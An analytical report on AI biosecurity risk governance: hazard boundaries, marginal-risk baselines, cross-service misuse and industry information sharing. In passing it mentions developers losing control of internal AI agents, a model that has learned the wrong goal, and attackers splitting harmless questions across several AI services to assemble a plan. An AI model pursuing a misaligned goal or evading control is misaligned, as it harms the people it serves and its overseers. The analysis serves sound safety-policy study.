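Rismani and colleagues draw the boundary around the processes of developing and using an AI system, because developers control the data and design choices but have little control over what a model learns from them. In one of their examples, the system is the process that produces a training dataset, one potential loss is privacy, and one hazard is that "the training dataset is not anonymized".

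Someone who tested only the finished model could miss this hazard, because the model might never repeat a patient's name even though the names are in a file that many employees can open. Guide 51's definition would also exclude it, because a loss of privacy alone does not count as harm there. In the biological case, a developer could likewise treat "the dataset contains unreviewed documents about biological threats" as a hazard of the data process and remove those documents before training, the only point at which it fully controls them. O'Brien and colleagues did something similar, though they didn't call it hazard analysis.

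A boundary drawn around a process needs as much care as any other. For a public website that turns text into images, Rismani and colleagues rejected "use of the demo" as a boundary because it was too vague to show whether anyone could control a given hazard. They chose instead the making and sharing of one kind of output, a storyboard for a video. Within that boundary, people control the prompts, the safety filters and the decision to publish. Rismani and colleagues also count a filter as badly designed if it suppresses too much legitimate use, so their method can account for L-2.

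Carlucci and colleagues study how a developer could lose control of AI agents that it uses internally. They put the boundary at the edge of the developer's organisation.

Feakins and colleagues criticise the field for identifying hazards inconsistently. One early proposal for AI safety cases counts only catastrophes with billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, while another includes a model's ability to help make weapons. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model's having learned the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the expected damage passes a billion dollars, and who decides. The California law raises a similar question with its threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. Leveson's approach avoids the question because stakeholders name the losses first and any unacceptable loss qualifies, so an attack that kills 30 people counts as L-1 just as a larger one would.

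Their second criticism is that developers argue about the wrong period. A typical AI safety case focuses on the decision to deploy, so it rests on the developer's failure to find problems in a finished model. Feakins and colleagues reply that an aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in a test, and that tests such as simulated bird strikes are one part of the argument. In their own example, the top goal is that a frontier AI system doesn't lead to catastrophic impact, and the supporting arguments cover development, deployment and the time afterwards. This boundary takes in a longer period but still includes only one developer's work.

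This example classes "CBRN capabilities" as a hazardous event, but nothing happens when a model merely has a capability. By the Guide 51 definitions that Feakins and colleagues use, the capability is a hazard, and the event might be a model giving usable help to an attacker. The difference affects the safety case, because evidence that a model rarely gives such help supports a claim about the event even though the model still has the capability.

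### The case for a narrow boundary

A narrow boundary makes it possible to test a system. Cunningham and colleagues could count weaknesses per thousand attempts because they had fixed which classifiers, model and questions belonged to the system. Nobody could run a comparable test on "society's resistance to biological weapons".

A narrow boundary also leaves one party accountable. The developer of a served model is accountable if the model helps an attacker, because it set the refusals and classifiers. If the system includes suppliers, police and hospitals, each can say another was responsible, as did the groups that left the software tape for a satellite launch untested. Carlucci and colleagues leave society out for a different reason. They accept that society has more at stake than the developer, but think combining the two levels would blur the system boundary and make the analysis "too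 diffuse to generate actionable requirements".

### The case for a wide one

A wide boundary can reveal hazards that no test of the model would find. Dobbe (2022) applies Leveson's work to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* and gives the example of software that predicts where crimes will occur. If the police already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily, officers acting on the predictions will still make more arrests there, even if the model's output is corrected with the methods researchers have proposed for removing bias. The arrest records may then train the next version. The designer can find this hazard only by including within the boundary the police practices that produce the data and use the predictions.

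Dobbe also describes a fatal 2016 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing the road. Tesla stated that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the lorry's white side against a bright sky, and emphasised that drivers must stay engaged. On that account, the inattentive driver was outside the system and had misused it. Investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board acknowledged both drivers' errors but found that the car's design had permitted too much reliance on the automation, including use against the manufacturer's guidance.

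An AI developer could do the same by banning weapons work in its terms of use and treating any violation as the user's fault. The investigators' reasoning suggests a better standard, which is to include foreseeable misuse in the analysis even when the contract forbids it. Users choose what they intend to do, but the developer controls how easily its product lets them do it.

Dobbe follows Leveson's rule that the boundary should include the conditions over which designers have some control, and he assigns the rest to institutions such as regulators. He also takes from her work four conditions for controlling a process: the controller needs a goal, the ability to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a correct model of how it behaves. A developer roughly meets these conditions for the model it serves, but nobody meets them for the society boundary. A government can act on suppliers and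 hospitals, but it sees few conversations with AI systems and none with a private copy of an open-weight model.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different tasks. Dobbe is right that the search for hazards should start with a wide boundary, since a narrow search can't find a problem that lies between two companies. Carlucci and colleagues are right that requirements should end up narrow, with each duty specifying a state that one named party can set and someone else can check.

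Most of the laws and company policies contain the second step without the first. The companies wrote thresholds such as CB-1 and OpenAI's "High" around the models they build, rather than deriving them from a list of society's hazards that also assigned shares to DNA suppliers and health services. The definitions therefore stay the same when the surroundings change. If every DNA supplier had to screen its orders, or a vaccine against the most likely agent became widely available, the same answers from a model could do less harm, but a developer would have no reason under the thresholds' wording to treat that model differently.

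## Which harms fall outside every boundary?

The society boundary seems to include everything. It contains the person who intends harm, the AI services, the suppliers, the police and the hospitals, so any death from a biological weapon would happen inside it. A harm that a developer's analysis leaves out would then still fall inside this widest boundary.

Leveson's rule for drawing boundaries answers part of this objection. Under that rule, a useful boundary includes the conditions that a designer can partly control, but nobody designs society as a whole. A government comes closest, but its control ends at its border. For example, it can require domestic suppliers to screen DNA orders but can only pressure foreign ones. Leveson also observes that social control structures often evolve without anyone designing them. A dangerous state can therefore be inside the boundary even though nobody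 can prevent it.

The society boundary is still useful, because Leveson asks for only some control, and governments have a good deal of it. The limits on that control may also change, since Leveson thinks people can analyse and redesign social structures that grew up unplanned. The objection is correct that the society boundary contains every harm, but that doesn't mean each harm has someone to prevent it. For a designer's purposes, a harm falls outside every boundary if no party has both the responsibility and the power to prevent the state that leads to it.

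### Three ways a harm can escape

Some states are uncontrollable. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can reliably reduce the number of copies, and only the person who might intend to kill controls that intention. People can prepare for these states, but giving anyone the job of preventing them would be pointless.

Other states are unassigned, meaning somebody could control them but no law or contract makes it their job. For example, the new US screening policy encourages manufacturers to take back older benchtop DNA machines but doesn't require it. In AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that responsibility for misuse is "extremely messy" if safety isn't a property of the model. As a start, they suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse.

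A harm can also fall outside every boundary when each party counts only the harm its own product adds to a baseline. If the harm is already in each baseline, every party finds a difference of zero, even if they all control their own products and calculate correctly. Leveson describes a similar problem in air transport, where traffic as a whole can slow down if each aircraft takes its own best path to a busy airport.

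### Two models with no uplift

Suppose two developers have released open-weight models, A and B, that are equally capable and have no protection. Either one gives an attacker all the available help, so having both adds nothing. The risks below use the invented numbers from the earlier examples.

| Models available | Risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 6 |
| A only | 24 |
| B only | 24 |
| Both | 24 |

To get the uplift, Clymer and colleagues subtract the risk that would exist if the developer didn't deploy its assistant. With only one model in the world, that is the same as the risk without any AI. With two, A's developer has to compare a world that has both models with a world that still has B:

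Uplift of A = 24 − 24 = 0

Uplift of B = 24 − 24 = 0

Joint uplift = 24 − 6 = 18

Each developer can correctly report that its model adds nothing, although the two models together have quadrupled the risk, from 6 to 24. If A's developer withdrew every copy of its model, the risk would still be 24. Only someone who could act on both models could remove the added 18 units.

A's uplift depends on the order of release. If A came out first, its uplift that day was 18, and its developer should have found this. Both developers get zero if they repeat the calculation later, or if each expects the other to release anyway. The second case is realistic. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) quotes a version of Anthropic's policy that let the company consider weaker safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones was "on track to imminently pass" a threshold.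 Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

A series of small increases in risk can have the same result. If six models each add 3 units to the risk left by the one before, the total rises from 6 to 24, yet no developer comes near a limit of 10 units of added risk per model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that each model can look incrementally safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable.

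Real models have been close substitutes. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that in August 2025, two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, did about as well as OpenAI's gpt-oss on a test of practical biology knowledge. Any of these developers could have argued that its model added little risk beyond that of the others, although test scores don't measure risk directly.

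Company policies allow this argument. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Meta's framework went furthest. A model met its critical threshold only if the harmful scenario "would not occur without this particular model". By that wording, neither A nor B would be critical, because an attacker could use the other. OpenAI's framework was stricter, allowing weaker safeguards only if the company confirmed the competitor's position, announced the change, judged that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and stayed more protective than the competitor.

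### When marginal risk is the right measure

Both developers are calculating marginal risk, which NIST also asks developers to consider. There is a good case for using it to decide on a single release, because it measures what that decision would change. If B is already public and nobody can recall it, withholding A leaves the risk of L-1 at 24 and adds to L-2 by depriving vaccine researchers of a useful model.

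This reasoning has wide support. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be judged against existing alternatives. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) considers the added risk minimal if an open model only repeats what is already cheap and accessible. The method doesn't always favour release. Narayanan and Kapoor report that, under a framework they helped develop, open models that find software weaknesses pose a low marginal risk, but those that make intimate images of people without their consent pose a substantial one.

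According to Wallace and colleagues, OpenAI gave more weight to the change in harmful capability for gpt-oss than in its earlier releases because it could do little once it had released the weights. But this is also a reason for caution about the estimate, since a developer that wrongly finds no change can't take the weights back.

The estimate of zero added risk depends on conditions that may not hold. Williams and colleagues list three for misuse: attackers know about the competitor's model, they can switch to it easily, and using both models gives them no extra help. They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely. Suppose every attacker has heard of A but a third of them would never find B. The risk with B alone would then be 18 units (two thirds of 24 plus one third of 6), so releasing A would add 6 units instead of none.

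A developer also has to judge how capable the other model is and how well its safeguards work, often from public documents. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that a comparison at release doesn't establish how much harm could follow, and proposes predefined triggers for repeating the evaluation. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still treats it as unclear how much risk open-weight models will add compared with closed ones.

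*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that marginal risk is now used to justify unacceptable risks. It also argues that because there are only three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should naively be three to ten times smaller than the total. The two-model example contradicts this, because each of its two developers has a marginal risk of zero rather than half of 18. A commenter imagined three developers with independent chances of 80% each. If those are chances of causing a disaster, the total risk is 99.2% with three developers and 96% with two, so each developer adds only 3.2 percentage points. The post's arithmetic is therefore wrong, but correcting it supports the main complaint, because each developer's marginal risk can be tiny even when the total is very high.

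Marginal risk is a sound guide to whether one more release makes things worse, but it can't establish that the existing level of risk is acceptable. When a developer reports only the added risk, no one in particular is responsible for judging the existing level.

### Four harms that might escape

A harm that seems hard to place can test each of the hazard statements for the weights, the served model, the application and society. The society column assumes that the person also has materials and a place to work, and that nobody who could intervene knows.

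| Harm | Weights | Served model | Application | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers collected from several services | No | No | Nearly | Yes |
| Weights copied beyond recall | Yes, but nobody can undo it | No | No | Yes |
| Skill learned lawfully and misused later | No | No | No | Yes, once the intention forms |
| Help that crosses borders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but no single government can prevent it |

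A user can assemble a usable plan from **harmless answers collected from several services**. If each part is harmless alone, no application is in the hazardous state, and no served model has given actionable assistance. The application statement comes closest to covering this case because it concerns a user who assembles a usable plan from many pieces, but it covers only one application's answers, documents and tools. The society statement covers the person who ends up with the plan, but by then every AI company has met its own requirement.

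People already combine services for other purposes. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes a group of Chinese-language accounts whose users refined phishing automation with ChatGPT and wanted to run it on DeepSeek. Another user, based in Russia, had ChatGPT write prompts that were apparently meant for a different company's video model. These cases don't show that the method would work for biology, where an attacker would also have to recognise which pieces matter and fit them together correctly. The state is unassigned because the companies could notice more of the pattern together than any of them could alone.

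If a model's weights can provide actionable assistance, the hazard statement for the weights exactly describes the case where they are copied beyond recall. The statement works before release, when the developer can still withhold the weights or remove the knowledge from them. After release, the developer can no longer control that state.

The copies then become part of other developers' environment, just as houses near a chemical plant are part of the plant designer's environment. A developer that compares its new model with what is already available will include the copies in the baseline. One developer's failure to prevent a hazard can therefore make the uplift from the next developer's model look smaller.

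**Skill learned lawfully and misused later.** Suppose a biologist learns a technique from an AI research assistant during approved work, and decides two years later to hurt people. The account was cleared, the purpose was genuine and the help stayed within the project. None of the hazard statements about the AI system was ever true. The society statement comes closest to covering this case. It becomes relevant when the biologist forms the intention, because they already remember usable instructions.

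Nobody can take the skill back once someone has learned it, so a developer could prevent this case only by refusing to teach such techniques to anyone, which would cause L-2 for every honest biologist. In a related case, NDTV's *Anthropic Says It Blocked AI Misuse After Its Whistleblower's Safety Warning* reports that Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have led to better vaccines and treatments, or made a virus more dangerous. Anthropic could judge the subject of the proposal but not what the applicant might want years later. The remaining controls are laboratory supervision, limits on materials, and colleagues who notice a change and know whom to tell.

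**Help that crosses borders.** The statements for the three narrower boundaries work well here because none of them mentions a place. A developer can refuse an uncleared account in any country. The society statement is harder to act on. A company in one country may know about a suspicious user but be unable to intervene, while the police where the user lives could intervene but don't know. The statement describes this state accurately, since nobody able to intervene knows about the user. But the safety constraint derived from it has no single owner, because no government commands all of the company, the supplier and the police force. International agreements could assign the parts of the constraint, so the state goes uncontrolled mostly because nobody has been assigned to control it.

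### Sharing signals between developers

AI developers could reduce the problem of collected answers by telling each other about suspicious users. The main channel for this is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes it as covering threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability.

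In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that member companies had exchanged material including collections of jailbreaks, and had developed resources for reducing biological risks from dual-use prompts. The update gives no figures and is the companies' own account of their work.

The agreement covers jailbreaks more clearly than it covers answers collected from several services. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines the category of "threats" as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them. It gives potential threat actors as an example, so members could share details of someone who attacks their safeguards. A person who asks each service ordinary questions isn't attacking any of them, so the agreement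 probably doesn't cover that person.

Developers have also used published reports to link users across services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) credits an Anthropic report with showing that an influence operation Anthropic had exposed came from an actor OpenAI had disrupted the year before. This is good evidence that sharing can connect activity on two services, though the connection came after both companies had identified the activity as harmful. Such reports have become routine, and Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists seven by OpenAI between February 2024 and June 2025.

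There is some evidence for biology too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and says the company shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Report Exposes Severe AI Misuse* (2026), five of the cases involved work that could support biological weapons. Neither account shows that another developer found the same people on its own service.

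Companies seem more willing to share information with rivals when it serves their commercial interests. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three rivals use the Forum to detect competitors who train models on their outputs, a practice that US officials think costs American developers billions of dollars a year. A company gains less by warning a rival about one worrying biology student, and doing so carries legal and privacy risks.

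Wider sharing could also increase L-2. If a classifier wrongly flags a virologist and the developer passes on her name, she could lose access to every major model because of one mistake. Developers should share evidence that others can check, and let each company decide for itself whether to act on it. Even then, sharing can't reveal what people do with private copies of open weights. The Forum's six members all belong to American companies, though the Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers.

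### Reporting incidents to the authorities

An incident report formally notifies a government body with legal powers that a defined event has happened, usually because a law requires it. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes this official reporting from the voluntary exchange of information among companies. Incident response is the separate work of containing the damage.

The AI Act already requires providers of the most capable models in Europe to report serious incidents. The breaches during cybersecurity tests in 2026 suggest that disclosure is valuable, since Anthropic searched its own records only after OpenAI had publicly disclosed a different attack. A regulator told about that attack could have sent the same warning to every developer at once. There is little public evidence so far of what regulators do with the reports they receive.

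Incident reporting works best for events that one party can recognise, such as the theft of weights. It works poorly when someone collects answers from several companies' systems, because no single company has an incident to report. Lawful teaching isn't an incident either, and a private copy of an open-weight model has no operator who would report its use.

Lower thresholds would catch more early signs. The Forum advises against setting them too low, because a flood of minor reports could hide the serious ones. It would keep the sharing of near misses voluntary. Its members would have to do the reporting, so they have an interest in narrow duties, but the concern is reasonable. If a regulator received every refused biology question, the reports would mostly be about students and patients. The Forum also points out that a duty to report doesn't create the capacity to respond. For help that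 crosses borders, that capacity must include a way to warn the country where someone can act.

### Counting from a world without the models

The harm hidden by subtraction would show up in developers' reports if they all used the same baseline, a world without such models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls this a "pre-AI" baseline, which could mean the technology of 2023, and contrasts it with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. In the two-model example, both developers would compare 24 with 6 and report 18.

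Researchers can measure parts of this baseline, as Hong and colleagues did with the internet-only group in their laboratory trial, but company policies haven't settled on it. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they meant. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) still found substantial differences between companies' capability thresholds. These differences make it hard for outsiders to compare requirements or verify that a model has crossed a threshold. Anterola, Ball and colleagues warn that without common minimum thresholds, developers could compete by lowering their safety standards.

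A fixed baseline has drawbacks. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) notes that a standard fixed at one point in time is clear and consistent, but could hold back careful developers while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. In the example, a limit of 10 would stop A even though B was already public and stopping A would save nobody. The baseline also gets harder to estimate over time, because fewer laboratories and people work without AI.

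Developers could avoid much of this by reporting both the effect of the release and the total increase since the baseline. For A, these would be 0 and 18. The first figure helps the developer decide whether to release, and a government can use the second to see how much risk suppliers, police and hospitals have to deal with. If the government added A's and B's totals, it would count the same 18 units twice and get 36.

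Someone still has to be responsible for the total. Williams and colleagues compare the problem to a legal case in which a worker was exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each company could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but some courts would still hold them all liable. A similar rule for AI would make both developers answerable for the 18 units, whichever baseline they preferred. It couldn't bring back weights that are already public, but it would give the developer of the next model less reason to use another company's release as an excuse.
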